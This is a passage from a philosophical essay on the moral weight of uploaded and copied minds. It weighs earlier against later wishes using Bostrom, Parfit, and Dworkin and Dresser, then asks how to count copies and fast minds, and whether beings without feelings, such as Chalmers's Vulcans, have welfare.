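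Suppose Joan wanted the arrangement, with strength 2, for 100 waking hours before the copying. Kay kept that wish for her first six hours. For the last four, she has wanted to live, with strength 40. Joan may still want the employer to go ahead, but the preference view used here counts only wishes about one's own life, and Joan's wish is now about Kay's life. The table compares five rules at six o'clock.

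| Rule | For deleting Kay | For letting her live | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her present wish counts | 0 | 40 | She lives |
| Every wish she has had counts once | 2 | 40 | She lives |
| Every wish counts for its strength times the hours she held it | 2 × 106 = 212 | 40 × 4 = 160 | He deletes her |
| Only the wish she held longest counts | 106 hours | 4 hours | He deletes her |
| The earlier wish binds her as a promise | The promise | Nothing that could outweigh it | He deletes her |

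Counting only the wish she held longest is the least plausible of these. A woman who wanted to be a nun from the age of twenty and lost her faith at fifty would have to wait until she was eighty for her new wishes to count. Counting only the present wish gives too little weight to earlier ones. An employer could edit Kay at five to six so that she agreed to be deleted, and nothing she had wanted before would count against it.

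### Bostrom's rule for wishes that last different lengths of time

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom defends the middle row of the table. He assumes for the sake of argument that fulfilled desires have ethical weight and asks how much their duration matters. In his main example, a man and a woman come into existence as adults, live for two hours and die. Long afterwards, you have to paint a wall one colour. The woman wanted it yellow for both hours. The man wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Their wishes were equally strong and well informed.

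If duration doesn't matter, each colour fulfils one wish and frustrates two, so you may as well toss a coin. Bostrom thinks this is unfair to the woman. Yellow would give her everything she wanted, while blue would give the man only half of what he wanted, so ranking the two equally treats half his satisfaction as worth all of hers. He also shouldn't gain extra weight just by changing his mind. If his favourite shade had drifted slowly from blue to green, he would have had infinitely many different wishes, and counting wishes would favour him over a thousand people who wanted yellow.

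His solution is to divide each life into short slices, say of a minute, and give equal weight to the wishes in each slice, other things being equal. Yellow then gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each. In general, the value of bringing about some outcome P is

Σ R(Pᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the slices i in which somebody wants P, and R is the weight of the wish in that slice apart from its duration. R depends on how strong the wish is and perhaps on how well informed it is. With slices of an hour, Joan and Kay between them supply 106 slices of strength 2 in favour of deletion, and Kay supplies 4 slices of strength 40 against it. Deletion wins by 212 to 160.

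If the employer arrives late, at half past seven, Kay has wanted to live for five and a half hours and her side has reached 220. He ought then to spare her, even though he ought to delete her if he arrives on time. An employer who deleted copies the moment they complained would keep the copies' side close to zero. Bostrom measures duration by the time an upload experiences, so pausing Kay for a century would not strengthen her claim, but running her faster would. At a thousand times human speed, she could make up the missing hour and a half in under six seconds.

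Bostrom also leans towards counting only wishes a person is conscious of. This changes the result, because Joan probably gave the agreement little thought after making it. If she and Kay actively wanted the deletion for only three hours in total, that wish counts for 6 units. Kay has thought about little else since two o'clock, so her wish not to be deleted still counts for 160.

The result also depends on how we describe the wish. Bostrom considers Simbad, a sailor who always wanted a burial at sea but decides in his last week, with a clear mind, that he wants to lie beside his wife in the churchyard. Bostrom's rule seems to favour the sea. But perhaps Simbad always wanted a fitting end to his life, and realised only in that last week that he had been a husband and father more than a sailor. The churchyard would then fulfil his lifelong wish. Bostrom adds that a later wish may be better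 informed, and that whoever arranges the funeral might aim to carry out Simbad's last instructions rather than maximise Simbad's satisfaction. Bostrom accepts that if we rule out every such explanation, someone who cares only about fulfilling desires should bury Simbad at sea.

Kay can make a similar argument. Joan has wanted to go on living for, say, forty years, or about 230,000 waking hours. She agreed to the deletion because she expected it to feel like forgetting a day, and Kay has discovered that it doesn't. Kay's wish to live is far older than the agreement if it is Joan's old wish applied to Kay's situation, but only four hours old if it is a new wish about a new person. I don't see how the formula could decide between these descriptions, and it adds little once we have chosen one.

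All these totals stop at the moment of deletion. Bostrom thinks future wishes matter as well, and if Kay lives, her side will presumably gain another 40 units every hour. A newcomer would have wishes too, but Bostrom argues that extending an existing life is better than creating someone new to live equally well for the same number of years, because it also fulfils the existing person's earlier wishes for her own future. That gives Kay an advantage over a stranger, but much less of one over another copy of Joan, whose future fits Joan's old hopes just as well.

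Bostrom also argues from special relativity against counting only a person's latest wish. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events have already happened, so they can disagree about which wish is the latest. Someone could then escape his obligations by travelling fast enough. This seems easy to fix by counting the latest wish that a signal could have reported to the employer by the time he acts, since observers at every speed will agree on which wish that is. A more serious problem for the rule is that someone could edit Kay at five to six.

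### Parfit's Russian and his wife

None of these sums treats the morning's agreement as a promise. Parfit gives the best-known case of a person who binds his later self in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

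Parfit thinks we can understand a wife who feels that she made her promise to her husband's younger self, and that his middle-aged self can't release her from it. Her feeling makes most sense if, as Parfit believes, a person's connection to his later selves can weaken over time, so that a distant later self is in some ways like somebody else.

Joan could make the same kind of arrangement by asking the employer to promise that he will delete her copy even if it begs him not to. But unlike a corrupted later self, Kay at six o'clock has the same ideals, memories and character as the woman who signed, apart from one day's changes, and she is as close to that woman as Joan is. The cases also differ because the Russian's young self has disappeared, leaving nobody who can speak for him, while the woman who received the employer's promise has two successors. If Kay releases the employer from his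 promise and Joan doesn't, it is hard to see why Joan's answer should prevail, especially when Kay is the one who will die.

Kay also has more at stake than the middle-aged man. She loses her life if the employer keeps his promise, and the employer gets his hardware back on time. If the wife keeps hers, the man loses an estate he never earned, and a great many peasants gain land.

### Dworkin and Dresser on a contented patient

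In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, found that she enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, while still competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which doctors could easily cure.

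Dworkin thinks treating Margo would violate her autonomy. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich or a book, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. When Margo was competent, she had a view about how her life should end. She can no longer form such a view, so he thinks nothing has replaced the old one.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that we should give priority to the patient as they are now. People who sign advance directives often know little about what dementia will be like, and they can't revise their instructions once they have experienced it. Many people also take life as it comes and care much less about its overall shape than Dworkin supposes. Dresser also raises the possibility that dementia changes someone so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the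 directive, in which case it would be odd for the signer's wishes to decide whether the patient lives.

Margo, like Kay, has a life she could enjoy, but an earlier decision calls for her death. Unlike Margo, though, Kay remembers signing the document, understands it and can argue with it. Dworkin's view supports Kay here. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions and asks his doctors to hold him to it even if he weakens, but who pleads for blood when the time comes. Dworkin says that respect for the man's autonomy does not require the doctors to ignore the plea. He would answer differently if the man were temporarily deranged and would be appalled, after recovering, to learn that he had received blood. On this view, an earlier decision stands until the person makes another one while still capable of autonomy, as Kay has done.

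Joan also has less at stake than Margo did. Margo may have feared that years of dementia would spoil a life she was proud of, whereas Joan's life goes on much as before whatever happens to Kay.

Dresser's point about ignorance applies especially to copies. Joan may have made this agreement two hundred times, but she remembers only the mornings, because the employer deleted every copy that reached six o'clock. She could learn something from recordings, which Hanson expects ems to keep. If most of the earlier copies didn't object, that would be some reason to trust her judgement, although those that did would deserve attention out of proportion to their number.

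### What Kay would still owe her employer

A patient who signs a consent form on Monday can refuse the operation on Tuesday. Perhaps she should pay for any time the surgeon lost, but he can't operate. Kay's agreement could work the same way. If she breaks it, she may owe the employer rent on the hardware, or the fee he would have paid for a worker who meant to stay, but this debt gives him no right to delete her.

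Joan might object that she wants to be able to bind her copies, because employers will pay less for copies that can change their minds. People do have good reasons to bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would ruin his judgement. But Kay's judgement is intact, and she has correctly noticed that she is the one who won't be there tomorrow.

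The employer could also retire Kay by running her very slowly, as Hanson allows. Slate Star Codex supposes that hardware for an em at normal speed costs $100 a year. At a thousandth of that speed it would cost ten cents, so $10 invested at 1% would pay for it indefinitely. But Kay would experience only about a week every twenty years, and five weeks' work on her building would take her about a century. She might well prefer this to deletion, but it would still frustrate much of what she has come to want.

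### How hedonism avoids the conflict

A hedonist doesn't have to choose between the morning's wish and the evening's, since neither matters in itself. As with Ada, the simple welfare calculus implies that the employer should keep Kay running if nobody else needs the hardware and delete her if the hardware could host someone slightly happier. Neither verdict depends on what Kay wants or on whether she and Joan ever agreed to anything. Her fear counts against deleting her, but the employer can avoid causing it by deleting her without warning at one o'clock, before she has begun to think about tomorrow.

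Ada's operator had to find a happier newcomer, but Kay's employer always has one available. Joan is on holiday, and a fresh copy of her will usually be in a better mood than one that has spent ten hours checking drawings. Unless tired copies recover quickly, hedonism therefore implies that the employer should use something close to the routine Slate Star Codex describes, in which a rested copy replaces each tired one.

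Many hedonists would want to avoid this by giving Kay a veto. They would then have to say whether she could waive it at breakfast, which would require a view about which of her two decisions overrides the other.

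## A thousand copies that all want the same thing

Joan came into conflict with one copy of herself, but Lena, another upload, has made a thousand copies of herself and keeps them all running. Their memories are almost full, and each copy wants room on a new computer to keep learning. The computer is big enough for all of them, but Max, an upload who has never copied himself, wants the whole machine so that he can rebuild the valley he grew up in, down to the last stone. If each copy's wish has strength 40 and Max's has strength 50, and we decide by adding up the wishes, the copies get the computer by 40,000 to 50.

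That sum counts a unit of Lena's desire as equal to a unit of Max's and each copy as a separate person. Anyone who includes preferences in a sum over persons has to defend a scale for measuring the strength of wishes and a way of counting the people who have them.

### Whether Lena's 40 and Max's 50 are on one scale

We can measure how much somebody wants the computer by asking what risk they would take to get it. Suppose each copy would accept up to a 4% chance of deletion, and Max would accept up to 5%. If deletion scores 0 and life with the computer scores 1,000, then life without it scores 960 for a copy and 950 for Max. The strength of each wish is the difference between life with the computer and life without it, which is 40 for a copy and 50 for Max.

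These figures show only that Max wants the computer more than a copy does, relative to how much each wants to live. If Max cares half as much about staying alive as the copies do, his 50 is worth 25 of their units. If he cares twice as much, it is worth 100. He would make the same choices either way, because the unit of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary, so we cannot learn from his choices how his units compare with Lena's. As Shulman and Bostrom note, the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, the best way to combine people's utilities is a weighted sum, but his theorem does not determine the weights.

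Yet people often compare the strength of each other's wishes, and these comparisons seem to make sense. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a compromise between models that assume precise comparisons and models that allow none. Suppose we know only that one of Max's units is worth between a quarter and four times one of Lena's. His wish is then worth between 12.5 and 200 of her units. We can't tell whether it outweighs one copy's wish, but six copies, with 240 units, definitely outweigh it. A rough scale is therefore good enough for this dispute if every copy counts. Comparing the copies with each other is also easy, since two copies in the same state presumably want the computer equally badly.

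### Giving everyone an equal say

Some methods put different people on one scale using only their preferences. The simplest is the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If deletion is the worst outcome for both Lena and Max, and life with the computer is the best, the rule gives Lena's wish a strength of 0.04 and Max's a strength of 0.05, the same ratio as 40 to 50.

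The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules look just as fair, such as setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and making all their scores add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) think the choice need not be arbitrary. They tentatively prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a person's scores spread around their average. They work mainly with rival moral theories, but think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

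A different example shows why the choice of method matters. Suppose there are ten possible futures, and Max gets the computer in five of them. He cares about nothing else, so those five score 1 for him and the other five score 0. A copy of Lena longs for one future, which scores 1, and dreads another, which scores 0. The other eight score 0.55 if she gets the computer and 0.45 if she doesn't. Under the zero-one rule, Max's wish for the computer counts as ten times as strong as hers in those eight futures. If we equalise the variance instead, it counts as about 4.6 times as strong.

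The answer also depends on which outcomes we include. If we include only two, giving the computer to the copies or giving it to Max, both methods give everyone's wish the same strength, so the larger group wins. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to set the scale across all the decisions that might come up, because otherwise no decision could matter more to one party than to another, and the method could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

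According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method of this general kind can be manipulated by lying unless it lets one party dictate the result or sometimes rejects an option that everyone prefers. An upload could manipulate the result without lying, by editing its own preferences. If Max removed his other wishes until he cared only about the computer, the zero-one rule would give all of his influence to that one wish.

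Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to equal-say methods:

- A digital thermostat might count for as much as a complex mind, because the methods ignore how sophisticated the minds are.
- The methods ignore the emotions and other signs by which we ordinarily judge how much people want things.
- They give the powerful the same weight as people with no power and no good alternatives, so the powerful may have no reason to accept the result.

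The thermostat is no problem in a dispute between two human minds, but the objection about emotions is more serious. If the copies are desperate for more memory and Max is merely fussy about stones, most of us would want to take that into account. Because both are human emulations, we could compare activity in the same parts of their brains, though Berridge's work on rats suggests that this might measure how strongly a person is drawn to something, not how much they value it. We could also weight each person's preferences by their bargaining power, but Shulman and Bostrom say that this comes dangerously close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to anyone who wants to help the weak.

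Using these methods to calculate P raises a further difficulty. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we might adopt them for fairness, to stop one person with enormously strong preferences from controlling every decision. The scores would then measure how much influence Max should have, not how much good the computer would do him, just as a fair voting system isn't meant to measure how much each voter cares.

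### A wish to be happy that counts twice

Even with a common scale, a wish to be happy counts under both H and P unless we restrict P to other wishes. Suppose each copy would gain 30 units of happiness from the computer, and 30 of the 40 units in her wish are a wish for that happiness. The other 10 are a wish to learn, whether or not she enjoys it. Max wants the valley for its own sake and would gain only 5 units of happiness from it. With λ at 1, a single copy's total is 30 + 40 = 70 and Max's is 5 + 50 = 55. If P leaves out wishes about a person's own feelings, the copy's total falls to 30 + 10 = 40 and Max's stays at 55, so she has the better claim only if her happiness is counted twice.

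One could defend the higher figure by treating feeling good and getting what one wants as separate benefits that happen to occur together. This is harder to believe about pain. If pain is bad because we mind it, as Parfit's painkiller example suggests, then the suffering and the frustrated wish for it to stop are nearly the same thing. Leaving such wishes out of P therefore seems safer.

To leave out wishes for pleasure, we need to know how much of a mixed wish they make up. We could ask a copy what risk she would take for the computer if she knew she wouldn't enjoy it. If she would accept only a 1% chance of deletion instead of 4%, then 10 of her 40 units are for learning itself.

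Copies can also cause double counting between people. If each of the thousand copies wanted each of the other 999 to have the room, with a strength of only 1, those wishes would add 999,000 units to their side. A view that counts only wishes about one's own life leaves these out. But if the copies regard themselves as one person in a thousand places, they can reply that these wishes are about their own lives.

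### How many people the copies are

The table gives the total strength of the copies' wishes under three ways of counting, assuming every copy keeps wanting the computer with strength 40. Max's wish has strength 50 throughout.

| What we count | Copies still identical | Copies after a year of separate lives |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Distinct minds | 40 | 40,000 |
| Original persons | 40 | 40 |

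The case for counting running copies is that each of them thinks, wants things and can suffer. In Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft*, the duplicated AI is again Shriya, who loves science and hates housework. If duplicates had fewer rights than she does, Shriya could create one to do the housework and never let it leave. Counting every copy in full prevents this, but it also lets people win disputes by copying themselves. Two copies, rather than a thousand, would have been enough for Lena to defeat Max, by 80 units to 50.

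Schwitzgebel imagines a rich AI that makes a million duplicates just before an election or a census. A seven-year waiting period before new copies could vote would only delay the problem. Even if each AI could duplicate itself only once a year, the population could grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Under Fehige's rule, Lena gets no credit for creating wishes and fulfilling them, but the rule doesn't help Max either, because once the copies exist, refusing them the computer frustrates 40,000 units of wishes.

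Counting only distinct minds removes the reward for making exact copies. This rule appeals to anyone who shares Kent's doubt that repeating an identical life adds much. But it would count identical copies in agony as one sufferer. It is also easy to cheat. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr. Evil wants to control a future AI that will act on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical copies compress to little more than the size of one. In case identical copies don't count separately, he gives each of them one unique experience, and they still fit. Lena could do the same by showing each copy a different card, which would raise her total from 40 to 40,000. A rule that gave less weight to similar minds would stop her, but it would need the measure of similarity that Kent couldn't find.

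Under the remaining rule, we count the person who existed before any copying. *3. Uploading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an upload inherit the vote and rights of the biological person it came from. If it makes copies, they share one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral worth. Someone who uploads without destroying their brain shares these with their upload. This fits the human sense of fairness, according to the post, and removes any reason to make copies for political advantage.

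Splitting one vote among the copies seems reasonable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar, noting that if biological humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change our constitutions to stop people from winning elections that way. Splitting moral worth is much harder to accept. If one copy's wish to stay alive had strength 40, it would count for 0.04, less than Max's wish for a slightly better view, at 0.05. This would remain true even after the copies had lived apart for a century and had only a childhood in common. An enemy could also steal Lena's file, run a thousand copies without her consent, and so reduce her moral weight to about a thousandth. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to Emma, whose makers combined scans from thousands of people.

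A vote is a share of control, and we can divide it to prevent abuse. How much a copy suffers or wants to live doesn't depend on how many others like her exist. It therefore seems best to count every running copy when we ask how good an outcome is, and to limit copying or make copies share a vote so that people can't exploit this. Those limits would have to apply before Lena made her copies, because afterwards a thousand people have a claim to be counted.

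Under one theory of identity, Lena would win before she had made any copies. If two later people are both identical to one earlier person, they ought to be identical to each other, which they plainly aren't. To avoid this contradiction, the philosopher David Lewis held that two people were there all along, sharing one body until the split. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* draws out the consequences for utilitarians with an example in which six people divide a pie of six slices. The first slice gives anyone 32 units of pleasure, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before. One of the six is scheduled to split into a hundred people next week. If all hundred are already present, giving them the whole pie instead of one slice adds 31 units each, or 3,100 in total, while the other five lose only 160 units in total.

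An upload that keeps changing has a similar advantage even if it never splits. Lewis imagines a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and changes completely every 137 years. If every 137-year stretch of his life is a different person, he is infinitely many people on his 300th birthday. Counting the programs that are running avoids both results, because Methuselah and the person with the appointment each have only one mind running.

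### A wish in a fast mind

Lena could have gained a similar advantage over Max by running one program a thousand times as fast. She would live through a thousand hours in each hour of clock time, and in Shulman and Bostrom's view, this subjective time determines how much well-being a longer life adds.

Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that a pain is no worse merely because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. He considers two explanations of what it is for time to feel slow. The first is that thoughts speed up compared with events around the person, which is perhaps why people in car crashes often report that everything slowed down. But faster thoughts don't in themselves make a pain worse. The second is that experience may come in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second.

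It is also not obvious why more frames should make a pain worse. Perhaps we are unconscious between frames, so more frames fill more of each second with pain. Mogensen replies that the pain is then worse because it takes up more clock time. The increase is also limited. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing all the gaps makes the pain 1 + y/x times as bad. Even with gaps nine times as long as the frames, a mind running a thousand times faster could suffer at most ten times as much per second.

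Many people find the opposite view obvious when they think about simulations. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, engineers run the recording on computers, some of which finish in under an hour while others take decades. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems every run must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Mogensen answers that we can call two experiences indistinguishable only if we match the moments of one with the moments of the other. If we match them by the clock, Simone's runs are very different. If we match them by how long they feel, we have already assumed that felt time is what matters. And if any matching will do, one second of perfectly uniform pain is indistinguishable from two seconds of it, although two seconds are surely worse.

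These replies weaken the argument from Simone but don't show that her fast runs contain less happiness. Mogensen allows that a better theory of felt time might defend the view he rejects. The car crash is also a poor model for a fast upload in a virtual world, where everything speeds up together, including whatever produces the pain, so nothing seems slow. If only clock time counted, eighty happy years lived in an hour would add about as much happiness as one pleasant hour of Max's life. I find that harder to believe than the view Mogensen attacks, but he is right that nobody has explained why felt time should be the measure.

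Even if running a program faster makes its happiness count for more, its wishes need not count for more. Lena either gets room to learn or she doesn't, and thinking faster doesn't make her want it more. If each wish counts once, fast Lena has 40 units and Max has 50. But when we counted Cora's wish only once, a long enough loop outweighed it. If we correct this by counting a wish for as long as someone holds it, as Bostrom does, we have to choose how to measure that time. Bostrom uses subjective time, so fast Lena builds up 40,000 units in an hour while Max builds up 50.

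Mogensen notes that other desire theorists also give weight to duration. Dorsey thinks a wish that someone holds for longer affects more of their life, and Heathwood thinks it matters how long someone wants a thing while having it. They too would have to say whether they mean time as the mind experiences it or time in the outside world. The same question arises in reverse for slow minds, and Schwitzgebel asks whether an AI running at a tenth of human speed should get a tenth of a vote, or a prison sentence ten times as long.

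### Why hedonism doesn't escape

Adding up happiness instead of wishes doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the computer would give each copy 40 units of happiness and Max 50. The totals in the table would be the same, and a hedonist would have to choose between the same three rules.

Very intense pleasures are also a problem for hedonists. Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose. Utilitarians would apparently have to give them everything. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but he noted that a large enough population has the same effect, which is not hard to imagine. Lena's copies are together a utility monster because there are so many of them.

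Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could also be monsters of the first kind. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Designers could build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torments, or perhaps more intense than anything a human brain can feel, and one such mind could outweigh Max and all the copies together.

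Extremely strong wishes are harder to build than extremely intense pleasures, if only because it is unclear what would make one person's wish a million times stronger than another's. Equal-say methods mostly rule such wishes out. A hedonist could do the same for pleasures by setting everyone's worst feeling at 0 and their best at 1, but would then face the thermostat objection again, because a mind capable of terrible agony would matter no more than one that can feel only mild discomfort. Hedonists usually say instead that intensity is a real feature of an experience, even if nobody can yet measure it across minds. A preference theorist can say the same about the strength of a wish. Difficulty of measurement is therefore as poor a reason for setting λ at zero as it is for dropping H.

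The operator could split the computer between Max and the copies. Shulman and Bostrom recommend compromise in a similar conflict, between humans and digital minds that benefit far more from resources. For a utilitarian, giving those minds 99.99% of everything would be almost as good as giving them all of it, and they would create so much wealth that the remaining 0.01% might be enough for humans to do extremely well. Suppose Max could build a rougher valley on 1% of the computer, which would fulfil 90% of his wish, while the copies lost 1% of what they wanted. Counting running copies, the split fulfils 39,645 units of wishes, less than 1% below the 40,000 from giving the copies everything. Counting original persons, it fulfils 84.6, compared with 50 from giving everything to Max. An operator who couldn't decide how to count the copies would therefore have good reason to split the computer,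 unless Max would accept only a valley that included every stone.

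## An upload that has wishes but no feelings

Lena, Max and every other upload discussed so far could feel pleasure and pain. But a program might preserve what a person wants and not how anything feels to them. Suppose two colleagues, Nora and Otto, spent years compiling a dictionary of a dying language and then uploaded. Nora still sees, hears and thinks, but she no longer finds anything pleasant or unpleasant. Otto has no experience at all, although he plans the remaining entries, argues about spellings, and pleads with the operator not to delete him. Each of them has 300 days of work left.

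Neither upload has any happiness or suffering ahead, so H is zero for both. On the simple welfare calculus, deleting them loses nothing, so the operator should do it even if the only benefit is sparing somebody a minute's boredom. If each wants to go on with strength 40, and those wishes count, letting one continue is worth 40λ and deleting it is worth −40λ. Continuing is then better for any λ above zero, as long as nobody else gains or loses. The size of λ matters much less here than whether the wishes of an upload that feels nothing should count at all.

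### Chalmers's Vulcans

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions, as a dog does and a cup does not. Philosophers from Bentham to Singer have held that this requires the ability to suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues against them by imagining "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but they feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still want to advance science or help those around them, because they think these things are important. No known human is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel physical pain and has little or no fear or sadness, is among the closest cases, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

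Chalmers thinks that you should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and that killing one Vulcan to save an hour of driving would be monstrous. In his view, killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human. If so, the operator must not delete Nora for a trivial reason.

Chalmers supports this intuition with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. Suppose Ada has 300 units of happiness ahead of her, someone with the same life but much fainter feelings has 3, and Nora has none. If the person with 3 units matters as much as Ada, it is hard to see why having 3 fewer would mean that Nora doesn't matter at all. A hedonist can reply that the three futures are worth 300, 3 and 0, so there is no sudden drop. But then saving the person with faint feelings does only a hundredth as much good as saving Ada, and Chalmers finds it monstrous to think that people with a narrow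 emotional range matter much less than others. The hedonist could give equal rights to everyone who feels anything, but then there would be a sudden drop between 3 and 0.

The argument gives less support to a preference term than it first appears to. Chalmers also imagines "pure thinkers", who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He thinks killing one would be a wrong comparable to killing an ordinary human, though he admits that thinking without any desire to think may be impossible. If he is right, frustrating a Vulcan's wishes can't be the main reason killing it is wrong. The main reason may instead be that conscious thought is valuable in itself, or that thinking beings are entitled to respect.

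A better test of the preference term would be to ask whether Nora's life goes better if she finishes the dictionary than if a fault destroys it on the last day without her knowledge. Many people would say it does, but as with Hugo's history of his home town, an objective list theorist can attribute the difference to achievement.

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, the philosopher Declan Smithies doubts that our reaction to killing Vulcans is reliable. He notes that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great work of art to save time on the way to work, though neither has moral status. Perhaps we object to deleting Nora because other people value her. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan still seems about as bad even if we stipulate that its death affects nobody else.

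### Whether Nora really wants anything

Smithies goes further and argues that nothing can be good or bad for a Vulcan. He imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It has sensations and thoughts but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Putting red objects near it can't benefit it, because it doesn't care whether they are there. He concludes that only a being that wants something for its own sake can have a life that goes well or badly.

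Nora seems to pass this test, since she works on the dictionary every day. But Smithies denies that being motivated to do something is the same as wanting it. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is compelled to turn on any radio he sees switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and the idea of turning on a radio doesn't appeal to him. His urge gives him no reason to turn on radios, and doing so doesn't benefit him. Smithies thinks the man has no tendency to feel positively about what he is motivated to do, and that Vulcans have none either.

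Chalmers answers that Vulcans, unlike the man with the radios, act on their judgements about what is important. Nora can explain that few people still speak the language and that their grandchildren will want to read it. Smithies holds that a belief about value can only pass on justification that originally comes from feelings. Chalmers points out that, by a similar argument, every justified belief about mathematics would need support from something other than beliefs. If that isn't a serious problem for mathematical beliefs, it isn't one for Nora's beliefs about value.

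Nora can also answer that, unlike somebody born a Vulcan, she loved the language before she uploaded. If feelings like that justify caring about something, they may still justify her present belief that the language matters, just as something she once saw can justify a belief she holds now. Smithies's argument is convincing for bare urges, such as the one that drew Berridge's rats to the electrified rod, but less convincing for an aim that somebody can explain and would give up for a good reason.

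Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, also doubts that Nora's wishes count, but for a different reason. He distinguishes being motivated to do something from finding it attractive. President George H. W. Bush said he accepted some of the Democrats' demands over the budget deficit because he felt he had to, although he didn't want to. Someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what she is most motivated to do, but still seems to give up something that would have been good for her. Following Heathwood and the philosopher Wayne Sumner, Mogensen concludes that fulfilling a wish benefits someone only if the wish involves a positive emotion, or at least a disposition to have one. If Nora has lost every trace of emotion, finishing the dictionary does her no good in this way, though he allows that she might still deserve respect or benefit from something else.

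### Goals without experience

Chalmers's argument doesn't extend to Otto. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that functions much like a human but has no experience. Chalmers would save one conscious human over five zombies. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that zombies have the same kind of unemotional wishes as Vulcans. Intuitively, he thinks such wishes are enough for moral status in a conscious being, but he doesn't have that intuition about zombies. He suggests that consciousness allows knowledge, friendship and fulfilled wishes to be valuable to someone, though their value may go beyond that of consciousness itself.

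Not everyone's reaction depends on whether the Vulcan is conscious. In an online discussion called *Would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp*, one reader would feel bad about trampling on a Vulcan's plans, but expected to feel the same if the Vulcan had no conscious experience. People who react this way may be responding to the Vulcan's plans rather than its consciousness.

The case for Otto starts from one influential account of desire, on which wanting something means being in a state that combines with your beliefs to produce behaviour that tends to bring it about. This definition doesn't mention experience, and even Ada still wants to live when she is too absorbed in something to think about it. So if fulfilling a wish is good for whoever has it, it should be good for Otto too. According to Mogensen, the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford accept this conclusion. *Futures with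 Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini for the idea that either desires or objective goods such as knowledge could give a computer system a welfare of its own without experience. If objective goods could do this, Otto might benefit even on an objective list view.

Kagan (2019) imagines a planet of robots that make art, have friends and raise families, but have no conscious experience. You capture a small robot and are about to cut it open when its mother begs you to stop. Kagan thinks you obviously should stop. He infers that a being has moral status if it has preferences about itself and acts on them, whether or not it feels anything.

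Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong to destroy the small robot, but he thinks we are responding to the child's protests and the mother's desperation, which are signs of emotion. If so, the example supports Otto only if emotions can exist without experience. Mogensen offers some evidence that they can. Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't affect how people said they felt, but did affect how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank. Mogensen also describes a driver who is too busy controlling a skidding car to notice her terror until she sees how hard she was gripping the wheel.

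This evidence bears only indirectly on Otto, because the people in the experiment were conscious. The effects were also weak, and critics suspect that the participants' feelings changed too slightly for them to notice. Mogensen also admits that it is hard to picture a desperate mother without picturing her feeling desperate, so he gives the robot example only modest weight. But if he is right, Otto's life could go well or badly because he has unconscious emotions, while Nora's wishes would not count, which is the opposite of Chalmers's verdict.

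### Thermostats and corporations

Anyone who accepts that goals are enough has to say which goals count. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature, and whether opening a window violates its preference. He asks whether a computer prefers to finish its calculations, and whether gravity prefers to pull a ball down. He thinks that by "preferences" we usually mean the desires of some kind of agent, especially a conscious one. But people and animals are also, in a way, very complicated thermostats. So unless we set a minimum level of complexity, he finds it natural to give a thermostat's preference some weight, but so little that he would rather frustrate ten million thermostats than leave a mouse shivering for 30 seconds.

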